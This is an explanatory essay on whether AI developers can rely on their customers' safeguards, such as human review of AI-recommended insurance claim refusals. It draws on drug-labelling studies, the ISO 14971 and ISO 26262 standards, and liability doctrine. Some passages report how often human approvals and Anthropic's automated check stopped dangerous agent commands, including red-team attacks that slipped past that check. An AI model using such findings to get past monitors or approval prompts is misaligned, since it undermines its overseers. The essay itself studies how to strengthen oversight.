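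Experience may have a similar effect. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Users sometimes skip a step because they correctly judge it unnecessary. Many of the neurologists who used botulinum toxin off-label had trial evidence supporting that use. Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because they would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

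### Who pays for a mistake?

Even a deployer that understands a check and has the staff for it may find that the check costs more than it saves the deployer. Suppose each claim an insurer handles carries an expected harm of $5, for example a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 loss. A check that costs $2 per claim and stops half of the harm saves $2.50, which is 50 cents more than it costs, so the check is worth doing when everyone's losses are counted.

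But suppose the insurer bears only a fifth of the harm, and claimants bear the rest. The check would then cost the insurer $2 and save it only 50 cents, so the insurer skips it.

In general, a check is worth its cost to the deployer when *s* × *k* × *H* is greater than *c*. Here *s* is the share of the harm that the deployer bears, *k* is the fraction of the harm that the check prevents, *H* is the expected harm per case, and *c* is the cost of the check. With the figures above, the check would be worth its cost to the insurer only if the insurer bore more than 80% of the harm.

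Improving the check would not be enough, because even a perfect one would save the insurer only $1. Cutting the check's cost to below 50 cents would work, which is a good argument for automation.

By the same calculation, some checks aren't worth doing at all. If reviewers stopped only 14% of the harm, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, the $2 check would save only 70 cents in total. The check would also stop being worthwhile if a better model made a tenth as many mistakes. The expected harm would fall to 50 cents a claim, so the check would lose money even for an insurer that bore all the harm, although each remaining mistake would be just as bad for the claimant.

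Money doesn't fully explain which checks people skip. Autopilot drivers bore much of the risk themselves and still looked away from the road. People act on the harm they expect, and a driver who has had a hundred uneventful trips may expect very little. Deployers may also perform checks that cost more than they save, out of habit or professional pride, or because a regulator requires them.

Enforcement could give the insurer a financial reason to perform the checks. Each check leaves the insurer $1.50 worse off, so the expected penalty for skipping one must exceed $1.50. If the developer detects one skipped check in 1,000, the penalty for each one it detects must exceed $1,500. Losing access to the model could easily cost an insurer more than that, but the threat only works if the insurer thinks the developer might find out. In New York City, complaints were supposed to reveal violations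 of the hiring law, but most of the state auditors' test calls never reached the department that enforces it.

If the insurer skipped the check because it was relying on the developer's work, economists would call it a free-rider. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this choice mathematically, though for a product's performance rather than its safety. In the paper, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and each specialist company either does further work to adapt it to its own field, free-rides by selling it as it is, or abstains from the deal.

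In a broad range of cases, the developer can predict which by knowing only the specialist's costs and revenue at the starting point, and how fast each would change with a little more work. However, the model assumes that everyone knows the cost functions. A real AI developer doesn't know what an adjuster's hour costs, or how often a wrongful refusal leads to a lawsuit against the insurer.

### When a rule for customers makes the developer do less

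The deployer's choice also depends on what the developer has already done, and the developer may adjust its own work to what it expects from deployers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, extend their model to cover this. The game runs as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
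2. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
3. The specialist builds on the result or walks away, in which case neither earns anything.
4. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety and performance.

Each company wants the largest profit it can get, and the developer anticipates how the specialist will respond.

The table applies their equations to a simple case that leaves out performance. Revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

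| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Requiring the specialist to reach 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though it was already above that level. The rule guarantees the developer that the specialist will make up any shortfall, so the developer now adds nothing. The specialist does more than before, but not enough to replace what the developer stopped adding.

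A minimum of 0.6 raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

Rules for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off. The companies could not reach this result by promising each other to invest more, because the developer knows in advance that the specialist would profit by cutting back once the developer had done its part.

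Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule for the specialist alone can backfire whenever costs are quadratic, as in the table, and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without it. In every such case, at least one minimum at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway will backfire. In simulations, backfiring also occurred when the companies could negotiate how to split the revenue. Badly chosen minimums for both companies can backfire too, but a rule for the developer alone never does. In a three-specialist example in the paper's first version, a rule for the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields and in total.

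These results depend on several assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- Customers pay more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra, the companies would invest nothing in safety without a rule, and a rule could not make matters worse. An insurer buying claims software may be close to this case, because the claimants who suffer from its mistakes do not choose it.
- The specialist can only add safety. In practice, as Williams and colleagues point out, companies that modify a model can also weaken its protections, sometimes by accident.
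- The specialist can supply whatever the developer leaves out. Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a medical software company can't easily identify weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying model.
- The specialist obeys the rule, because the penalties are strict.

The assumption that the specialist will obey the rule matters most. Suppose the developer expects the specialist to reach 0.4 and adds nothing, but the specialist ignores the rule and adds only 0.25, the amount that is profitable. The final safety is then 0.25, half of what the companies would have achieved without the rule. A developer that overestimates its customers' compliance can therefore do more harm than one that didn't rely on it.

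A usage policy could tempt a developer in the same way as a regulation could. If Anthropic or OpenAI believed that qualified people were reviewing every refused claim, the company would have less reason to reduce wrong refusals. There is no direct evidence that either company has cut back for this reason, and Laufer cautions that the model does not measure any existing law.

The model also leaves out how hard it is in practice to regulate specialists. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for upstream developers will be necessary, but they are more hesitant about regulating the companies that modify models. These companies are so numerous and varied that a uniform rule would probably fit badly and burden small firms most. Williams and colleagues would reserve direct obligations for cases where such companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

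### What can a developer predict?

Average rates of checking are the easiest to predict, especially when nothing has changed. The best forecast of glucose testing after the diabetes warning was the rate before it. An AI developer could survey its customers to estimate how often they check on average, but it would have to repeat the survey often. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, a survey's estimate of the share would be off by about ten points after ten weeks.

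Some characteristics also help predict where checks will happen. Hospitals in a larger system, which presumably had more staff and money to draw on, checked their predictive models much more often than independent ones. The number of earlier prompts also helps predict checks, whatever the reason.

Automation may be the best predictor of whether a check is performed, since boredom doesn't affect machines. Staff who cleaned endoscopes with a machine completed all the required steps far more often than those who cleaned by hand. Claude Code's automated check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session had run. Automation also leaves the developer with less to predict. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made this check the default for all 550 of its employees. To forecast whether the check will run there, Anthropic mainly needs to know one company setting rather than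 each employee's habits.

Predicting which individual deployers will skip checks is much harder. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hospital customers, 800 in hospital systems and 200 independent (an invented mix). If they checked their predictive models for accuracy at the rates ONC found, 76% in systems and 41% elsewhere, 192 of the system hospitals and 118 of the independent ones would not check. A developer that concentrated on independent hospitals would miss 62% of the hospitals that skip the check, and 82 of the 200 it singled out would already be checking.

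That is one of the stronger predictors available. The characteristics that Vijay and colleagues linked to off-label prescribing in psychiatry would be almost useless for predicting skipped checks. In the GPT Store, a chatbot's theme predicted breaches very well, but the theme could itself be the breach, as with a virtual girlfriend. A developer who knows that an insurer handles claims can infer that the insurer ought to review refusals, but can't infer whether it does.

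### What can a developer see?

A developer could rely less on prediction if it could observe how its customers work. How much it can observe depends on how they access the model.

Anthropic can observe user oversight best in its own products. In Claude Code, it can follow a whole session and record when the user approves an action, rejects a plan or interrupts. Even there, it can't tell whether the user read a command before approving it.

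A developer sees the requests a customer's software sends and the model's answers, but little of the rest of the customer's system. Anthropic cannot reliably group these requests into sessions, so it examined 998,481 tool calls individually. Of these, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way.

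The 73% could be too high or too low. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. But some customers may have people review the output later, as an insurer's adjusters would, in systems Anthropic can't observe. The company could not even tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

Developers see even less when customers use their models through a cloud reseller. On Bedrock, AWS runs copies of the models in accounts that the developers cannot access, so they cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the models' answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* likewise states that Anthropic staff have no access to the infrastructure. For some models, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse automatically, but its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not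 share this traffic with outside developers. The security research firm Securosis has accused AWS of breaking its promise to keep customers' data from developers, though the promise remains in AWS's documentation. If AWS keeps that promise, Anthropic can see little of what an insurer does with Claude through Bedrock, even though Anthropic's usage policy still applies.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, doesn't see what people do with their own copies unless those people report it. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks how people use open models and shares that information.

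### Developers could ask

Developers could avoid much of this ignorance by asking their customers what checks they perform. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend surveys and other user research for this sort of purpose. Anthropic already has a form that could include such questions. When Bedrock opened most developers' models to customers automatically in October 2025, new users of Anthropic's models still had to submit details of their intended use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

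On the form, customers give their company's name, website and industry, state whether the users are inside or outside the company, and describe what they plan to do with the model. The form has no question about safeguards. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits it, and customers who connect through a route called bedrock-mantle don't have to complete it.

A developer could also ask customers how many cases need review and how much time their staff spend reviewing them. If an insurer reported that 2,000 claims a month needed review and that its adjusters spent 80 hours a month on them, the average would be 2.4 minutes per claim. The developer would not know how well the adjusters used that time, but it would know that they were not spending fifteen minutes on each claim. It could also ask how many recommendations the adjusters had overturned last month. An insurer that couldn't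 answer probably wasn't keeping track.

Customers may give false answers, or not know the true ones, like the hospital staff who couldn't say whether anyone had evaluated their AI. They may also have reasons not to answer. Pratt and Tanjaya list privacy restrictions, contracts, trade secrets and fear of legal scrutiny among the barriers to sharing such information. Because there is no agreement on who should collect it, companies can also blame one another for not collecting it.

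The developer may not want to know either. If a customer admits that nobody reviews its refusals, the developer must either confront a paying customer or knowingly tolerate a breach. Asking might also drive customers to competitors that don't ask, since four of the five developers that PIRG tested asked new customers no substantive questions.

A voluntary survey would probably miss many of the deployers that matter most. European companies were much more likely to tell their chemical suppliers about a problem when the law required it than when reporting was voluntary. AI developers could similarly use their contracts to require customers with high-risk uses to report each year who reviews the model's recommendations and how long they spend on them.

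## How could a developer test its reliance on customers' safeguards?

If insurers had to report each year how long their adjusters spend on each refusal, an AI developer would know more than it does now, but it would still have to trust the insurers' reports. Companies that want to sell a medicine without a prescription have a similar problem, because no doctor will check who takes it. US regulators therefore expect many of these companies to test, before the drug goes on sale, what ordinary people do with it and its label.

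### Questions about the label

A label comprehension study tests whether people understand a medicine's label and can apply it to an imaginary case. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives the example of asking people how many teaspoons to give an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds. When a question has only two possible answers, someone who guesses will be right half the time, so researchers also ask people to explain their answers. The studies include people who read poorly, since those people will buy the medicine too.

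The company sets a target before the study begins, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. If the target is 90% and 188 of 200 people (94%) answer correctly, the label fails because the interval starts just below 90%. It would pass if 940 of 1,000 people answered correctly.

The FDA warns that these results "do not predict consumer behavior". In the fentanyl programme, most prescribers could state the rule about opioid tolerance, yet many patients without tolerance still got the drugs. An AI developer could cheaply test its usage policy this way by asking claims staff whether someone must review a partial payment, and why. If many got it wrong, the developer would know that it had to rewrite the policy. But it couldn't tell whether anyone reviews the claims, even if nearly all the staff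 answered correctly.

### Deciding whether the rule applies

In a self-selection study, people read the label and decide whether the medicine is suitable for them, given their own health. Deployers make a similar decision when they classify their own use of a model. The insurer has to decide whether its model's output is a recommendation, which needs a review, or only a summary, which doesn't.

Merck tried for years to sell lovastatin, which lowers cholesterol, without a prescription. It proposed the drug for men 45 or older and women 55 or older with moderately high cholesterol and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. In its SELECT study, more than 1,400 people visited a mock shop, with a pharmacist on hand, and decided whether the drug was right for them. About 72% decided correctly, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*.

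Wolfe described much worse results from the same study in *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*, which he gave to the FDA's advisers for the consumer group Public Citizen. Citing an analysis by an FDA medical officer, he said that 75% of the people who chose to buy the drug were unsuitable for it.

Both figures can be right, because most of the correct decisions were not to take the drug. The table shows this for one group of 662 people. The exact counts come from MDedge. The other two counts are estimates that assume Wolfe's 75%, an average for the whole study, also applied to this group.

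| | Drug suitable | Drug unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | 34 | about 102 |
| Chose not to take it | about 87 | 439 |

The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes three success rates that a company could calculate from such a table. Here, 71% of all participants decided correctly, as did about 81% of those who should not take the drug. But only 25% of those who chose the drug were suitable for it. The guidance recommends that the company pick its main measure before the study starts, so it can't choose the most favorable one afterwards.

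An AI developer would need to measure how many of the AI's errors customers' reviewers catch, as well as how often the reviewers' decisions are correct. If an AI gives an insurer 2,000 recommendations, two of them wrong, and the adjusters approve them all, 99.9% of the adjusters' decisions are correct even though they caught neither error.

The FDA had already rejected lovastatin twice (FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing*, 2007) when its advisers voted 10 to 2 against the third application in December 2007. Merck argued that some high-risk people who wanted the drug weren't seeing a doctor anyway and would be better off taking it (KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status*). That may be true of some of them, but more than half of the participants who already took a statin said they would switch to Merck's version, which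 was weaker than some prescription statins.

### Letting people use the product

In an actual-use study, researchers record what people do when they buy and use a product with only its instructions to guide them. Before SELECT, Merck had run one called CUSTOM, with 3,316 people in 14 shopping malls. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reports that 55% of those who used the drug had at least one condition the label gave as a reason for caution. Only 63% had the follow-up cholesterol test the label advised.

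People disagreed about these results too. According to Wolfe, the FDA's review found that just 14% of participants had initially chosen correctly without a doctor's help. But The Pink Sheet Daily's *CUSTOM Study* reported that a former chair of the FDA's committee on non-prescription drugs, by then a consultant to the makers, said the data supported safe use. Almost half of the high-risk patients who used the drug had discussed it with a doctor first. In January 2005, though, most of the FDA's advisers expected people to consult doctors less once the drug was on the shelves, and the advisers voted 20 to 3 against it. People may perform a safeguard during a trial partly because they are in a trial.

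Pfizer's trial of non-prescription atorvastatin, another statin, tested something closer to what AI developers ask of deployers, because after buying the product people had to get their cholesterol checked and act on the result. trials.co's *Actual Use Trial of Atorvastatin Calcium 10 mg* lists 1,311 participants and 37 pharmacies. The label called for a check between weeks 4 and 12, but Pfizer defined compliance generously and also accepted a check as early as week 2 or as late as week 26, or a doctor's word that no test was necessary. Even so, according to Drug Store News, the company admitted that the trial had failed on both the check and the follow-up, and it gave up its plan to sell the drug without a prescription.

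Researchers then tried rosuvastatin, a third statin, with a web app that took over the hardest decision. In an AstraZeneca-sponsored self-selection study, participants' results with the app matched an independent clinical assessment more than 95% of the time (HBW Insight's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem*).

The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes the actual-use trial that followed. Its 1,196 participants entered their cholesterol, their blood pressure and the other medicines they took, and the app displayed "Do Not Use", "Ask a Doctor" or "Ok to Use". The app's result matched a clinician's in 90.7% of cases. Participants who went on to take the drug for six months took 95% of their pills, according to pill counts, and their "bad" cholesterol fell by 35.5% on average. The Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led the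 trial, concluded that people could select and manage this treatment with the app's help.

The result isn't directly comparable with lovastatin's 72%. Participants met a clinician online before starting treatment, which shoppers would not do, and only 4.1% of them had limited literacy. The 90.7% is also an overall rate, which can be much higher than the rate among the people who chose the drug, as it was in SELECT. But the app probably helped, because people only had to enter facts about themselves correctly instead of weighing several conditions on a label.

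An AI developer could do the same to determine which deployers need a reviewer. It could ask the insurer, in a short questionnaire, whether the model recommends a decision, whether that decision could hurt the claimant, and whether a fixed rule settles the matter, then tell the insurer whether it needs a reviewer. To test the questionnaire, the developer could have its own policy staff classify a few hundred deployments separately and compare the results. The most important result would be the share of deployers told "no reviewer needed" that did need one.

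Since May 2025, US rules have let drug companies require buyers to complete an extra step of this kind when a label alone is not enough (Hayes, 2025, in *Convergence*). But as of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug under these rules, according to its *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024).

### How Europe checks after a drug is on sale

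European regulators also want to know what happens once a medicine is in ordinary use. Companies that reduce a drug's risks through warning letters, checklists or patient cards have to find out whether these work. The European Medicines Agency sets out how in EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024). The company should find out:

- whether the material reached the intended people
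- whether they understood it and changed what they do
- whether fewer patients came to harm, if anyone can measure this.

The company should usually do a first evaluation within 12 to 24 months and an overall one within four years. Before each study, it should define success, for example by comparison with earlier rates. To measure behaviour, the EMA suggests using figures such as the share of patients who have a recommended test, which researchers can often get from medical records. The company should also look for unwanted effects, such as doctors withholding a drug from patients who would benefit from it.

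Companies have not always met this standard. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) found 19 such studies with results in the EU's register, covering 42 measures of success. The reviewers, some of whom worked for the drug company Bayer, classed half of the measures as successful. But most of the studies set no threshold in advance, and the reviewers accepted a study's own conclusion that a measure had worked. They classed a missed target as "inconclusive", so no result could count as a failure.

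The review's counts imply that 13 of 19 measures from surveys were successful, compared with 8 of 23 from studies that used existing data. The reviewers had too little information to judge another 13 of those 23.

One survey asked 800 doctors about quetiapine, an antipsychotic that can cause weight gain and high blood sugar. The study counted their monitoring of patients as a success, but was inconclusive on whether they had received the educational materials meant to encourage it. The doctors were also describing their own behaviour, which is weak evidence given how few US patients on antipsychotics had glucose tests in the records. In a much smaller but more direct study, researchers watched 40 patients and carers to see whether they administered romiplostim, a drug for a bleeding disorder, correctly at home.

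AI developers would need a faster schedule, because a usage policy like Anthropic's can change every year. They should also look for unwanted effects. For example, an insurer might respond to the review requirement by having its model write "summaries" that everyone treats as decisions.

### Four tests for an insurer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether human review protects claimants at the insurer from the earlier example and at 49 others like it. Each has 2,000 recommendations a month that need review, of which two are wrong refusals. The developer arranges four tests, with these invented results:

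| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Adjusters explain which claims need review | 95% are correct |
| Simulation | Adjusters work through practice files, some with wrong refusals | They stop 70% of the wrong refusals |
| Seeded faults | Wrong refusals appear among the adjusters' real work | The insurers stop 34 of 100 |
| Unannounced audit | An outsider examines last month's files and logs | 85% of recommendations had a review |

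The simulation should use the insurers' own software, allow the usual time per file, and involve ordinary adjusters, including new and temporary ones, rather than a few that a manager has picked. To get a useful number of errors, the tester has to make them much more common than in real work, which probably makes the adjusters more alert. The 70% is therefore likely to be too high.

A seeded-fault test plants a known error in real work, arranged so that missing it does no harm. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was such a test, though it used paid testers instead of customers. At an insurer, it could work like this:

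1. An experienced adjuster writes up imaginary claims that the insurer ought to pay. The errors resemble ones the model has really made, such as overlooking a receipt or applying the wrong clause.
2. The insurer's software mixes these claims into the normal flow, each with a recommendation to refuse.
3. If the adjuster overturns the refusal, the tester counts the error as stopped. If the refusal goes through, the software records it and sends no letter.
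4. The tester also counts how many correct refusals the adjusters overturn, because someone who overturned everything would stop every planted error.

Planted errors must be rare to be realistic. If one insurer planted 100 in a month, wrong refusals would be about 50 times as common as usual, and adjusters would soon notice. If it planted two a month, it would need more than four years to reach 100, whereas fifty insurers planting two each would reach 100 in a month.

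If insurers stopped 34 of the 100 planted claims, the 95% confidence interval for the group's rate would run from about 25% to 44%. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because adjusters in the same office tend to make the same mistakes. Two planted claims per insurer would reveal almost nothing about any particular insurer, so the test can estimate the group's average but can't identify the worst insurers.

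If the audit found that 85% of recommendations had a review, and the insurers stopped 34% of the planted errors, then reviewers caught about 40% of the errors they looked at (0.34 ÷ 0.85). Better training or more time per claim might raise that 40%, while enforcing the review requirement could deal with the 15% of recommendations that had no review.

An audit alone would be a poor way to measure the catch rate. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an auditor who rechecks 300 random files has a 74% chance of finding no wrong recommendations (0.999³⁰⁰). The auditor could easily conclude that reviewers were doing well when those files had contained no errors for them to catch.

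### How much risk does a check remove?

To estimate the share of risk that a check removes, a developer can multiply the share of dangerous cases where the check is in place by the share of those cases it catches. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for Claude Code's permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, so the prompts were on in at most 75%, and testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The prompts would have removed about 10% of the risk (0.75 × 0.136).

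This estimate assumes that dangerous commands were equally common with the prompts on and off, and that users catch the same share of them on their own projects as the testers did. If half of the dangerous commands came up with the prompts off, the estimate would fall to about 7%. If users caught 40% on their own projects, it would rise to 30%. The 75% also overstates how often users saw a prompt, since many had written rules that let commands skip it even when prompts were on.

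The insurers' 34% doesn't need to be multiplied by 85%, as long as the planted claims enter the system at the same point as the model's recommendations. Adjusters will then review some of them and others will go straight through, so the 34% already accounts for skipped reviews, and multiplying would count those twice.

An average compliance rate can overstate how much risk a check covers. As in the earlier example of 100 insurers, 90% compliance covers only half the risk if the deployers that skip the check account for the other half.

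To avoid this mistake, the developer can sample recommendations instead of companies. An insurer that handles a tenth of all the refusals would then supply about a tenth of the sample. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because some insurers may have more wrong refusals than others for the same number of claims. But the developer can count refusals without rechecking them, which it would have to do to count the wrong ones.

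### How many deployments are enough?

If a tester checks 300 randomly chosen deployments and finds that all perform the safeguard, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all deployments skip it. If 1% skipped it, the chance of finding none of them in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance would be lower still if more than 1% did.

A quick rule is to divide three by the number of deployments checked.

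| Deployments checked, with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure among 300 deployments raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The limit also depends on how reliably the tester recognises failures. If the tester notices only half of the skipped checks, finding no failures in 300 deployments supports a limit of about 2%.

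Deployers that refuse to take part are a bigger problem. If 270 of 300 sampled deployers agree and all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, because the other 30 might all have failed. The EMA tells companies to consider whether their results extend to people who did not respond. AI developers would have particular reason to do this, since a deployer with no reviewers has a motive to decline. Drawing a random sample is also difficult when many customers come through a cloud reseller, because the developer may not have a list of them.

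Even a perfect sample is of limited use against rare disasters. If 1% of 10,000 deployers skip the check, that is 100 deployers, and a sample of 300 with no failures doesn't show which ones they are.

### Predictions before measurements

Developers should publish the compliance rates they expect before running any of these tests. Comparing the results with those predictions shows whether a developer can anticipate what deployers will do, not just how many perform a check this year. This matters whenever the developer launches a new product and has nothing yet to measure.

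Drug companies already do part of this. The FDA recommends that a company deciding how many people to recruit for a self-selection study start from its "best guess" of the true success rate, preferably based on a pilot or on similar drugs. An AI developer could make a similar guess for each safeguard and each type of deployer. For example, it might predict that 60% to 80% of insurers review at least 95% of their refusals.

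The prediction has to be specific enough to be wrong. Pfizer's rules for timely cholesterol checks are a useful model because they settled in advance how to classify someone who was a week late. A developer would similarly have to decide whether a ten-second review counts. It should also state its confidence in each predicted range. If it gives 20 ranges and is 80% confident in each, about 16 should contain the measured rate. Very wide ranges would make this easy, so reviewers should give more credit for narrow ranges that contain the measured rate.

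A developer's predictions should also have to be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as assuming customers will comply at the same rate as last year. If the predictions aren't more accurate, the developer's knowledge of its customers adds nothing to the forecast.

Publishing a low prediction would embarrass the developer, and an insurer that read that most of its competitors skip reviews might feel freer to skip its own. The developer could instead give the prediction to an independent body to publish with the results. The developer then could not quietly change its prediction, and insurers would not see it before the test.

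### Who should run the tests?

Privacy is one of the harder obstacles, because insurance claims contain medical and financial details that claimants never agreed to share with an AI company. Planted claims avoid this problem because the claimants are imaginary, but an audit needs real files. An outside auditor could examine them at the insurer's office and send the developer only the totals. Even with this precaution, some tests may be impossible. In one study that Vora and colleagues reviewed, confidentiality rules prevented researchers from recruiting any patients.

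Adjusters can also fairly object to secret tests, especially if they could lose their jobs over a bad result. Their employer could tell them that planted claims will appear from time to time, without saying when, and promise to use the results to judge the office rather than individuals.

Such a warning may change what the test measures. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which people caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The game's threats may have been easier to spot, but people playing a game about dangerous commands presumably also expect to see some. If adjusters read more carefully because any claim might be a test, claimants benefit for as long as the tests continue. But the developer can't assume that insurers without such tests do equally well.

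The workload looks manageable. If each planted claim takes two hours to prepare and each of 300 audited files takes fifteen minutes, the two tests would take 275 hours. At fifteen minutes per claim, the fifty insurers' normal reviews would take 25,000 hours a month. Persuading fifty companies to allow access to their claims software would probably take much more effort than the tests.

Neither the developer nor the insurer is a good choice to run the tests alone. The insurer wants to pass, and the developer may want a high score to reassure regulators or, as with Claude Code's prompts, a low one to justify a new product. Anthropic took a better approach when it tested its automated check against attacks. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety firm, shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could fix the weaknesses, then tested the improved check on others that Anthropic had never seen.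 Across both sets, the improved check missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. An outside tester could likewise write the planted claims and keep them from both companies, so that nobody could coach the adjusters.

Such a tester would still need access. The consumer group PIRG could sign up for AI developers' services without anyone's help, but nobody can plant a claim in an insurer's software without the insurer's cooperation. Developers could make that cooperation a contractual condition of high-risk use, though they might lose customers to competitors that don't. Regulators could require it of everyone, but a requirement alone may not produce quick results. After the FDA ordered the makers of duodenoscopes to test hospital staff, they took three years to finish their first tests.

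## When may a developer count on its customers, and when should it build the protection in itself?

While such tests are under way, a developer must decide how much to assume about its customers. Makers of medical devices, medicines and car parts have faced this decision for decades, and standards bodies, courts and regulators have given them different answers.

### Design first, information last

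ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by Jos van Vroonhoven, explains how the standard ranks a manufacturer's options. Van Vroonhoven works for Philips and led the group that wrote the 2019 edition.

1. The manufacturer first tries to design the danger out, for example by making a single-use device impossible to reuse.
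2. If it can't, it adds protective measures, such as a cover over high-voltage parts or an alarm.
3. If the risk is still too high, it gives users information, such as warnings, instructions and training.

The manufacturer must verify that its measures work and then estimate the risk that remains. If that risk is unacceptable and the device's benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

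A usage policy that tells an insurer to review refused claims is information in this sense, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

European authorities once went further and gave manufacturers no credit for reducing risk by informing users. CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the European edition of the standard, included an annex comparing it with the EU's medical-device directive. Under the annex, manufacturers could not "attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users", though they still had to provide that information. Suppose a device injures ten patients in 100,000 when staff ignore the manual and two when they follow it (invented figures). The manufacturer would have had to assess the risk as ten in 100,000.

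The reasoning supported only part of the conclusion. The directive required manufacturers to tell users about the risks that remained after all other measures, and telling people about a remaining risk does not make it smaller. But a manual also contains instructions that prevent harm. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group made this objection in its *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). (Notified bodies are the organisations that check many devices before companies can sell them in Europe.) The group accepted that a manufacturer should claim no risk reduction for disclosing a remaining risk, but argued that an instruction on how to avoid a danger can count as a safety measure. It told auditors to ask for proof that such instructions work.

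The European Commission did not accept the paper, and many of its authors, including van Vroonhoven, worked for manufacturers. Still, the distinction is sound, and later law came closer to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the directive, keeps the same ranking but lists safety information and training as a way of reducing risk. It now states the duty to disclose remaining risks in a separate sentence. Van Vroonhoven reports that the 2019 standard and the regulation no longer conflict on risk management.

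The remaining requirement is evidence that the customer's safeguard works. Duodenoscope makers would have struggled to provide it, because trained staff often could not follow the makers' cleaning instructions. AI developers could adopt the same principle and claim credit for a customer's safeguard only to the extent that they can show it works.

### The doctor in between

US law is more lenient with drug makers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, they can generally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor. The rationale is that the doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the risks and decides whether to prescribe, and the patient can't get the drug without a prescription.

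The doctrine settles whom the maker must warn. It does not establish that doctors heed the warning, and many fentanyl prescribers evidently didn't.

Courts have also made exceptions where the reasons for the doctrine are missing. In mass vaccination programmes, for instance, there may be no doctor who considers each patient individually, so some courts have required the maker to see that patients get a warning. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a maker that advertises a drug directly to consumers can't always rely on having warned their doctors. A year earlier, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, had proposed more generally that a maker should warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

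This exception fits AI well. An adjuster with fifteen minutes, the whole claim file and the authority to overrule the model can protect the claimant, but a one-minute review is closer to the mass vaccination programme. A developer that knows its customers allow one minute per claim has little excuse for treating the adjuster as a learned intermediary.

Even a proper intermediary may not relieve the supplier of all responsibility, as the Autopilot verdict showed.

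### Assumptions that the customer must check

Companies that make electronic parts for cars often don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets them develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". A chip maker, for example, has to assume what the car will need from the chip and what the rest of the car will do for safety. It writes these assumptions down and passes them to the company that builds the chip into a braking system.

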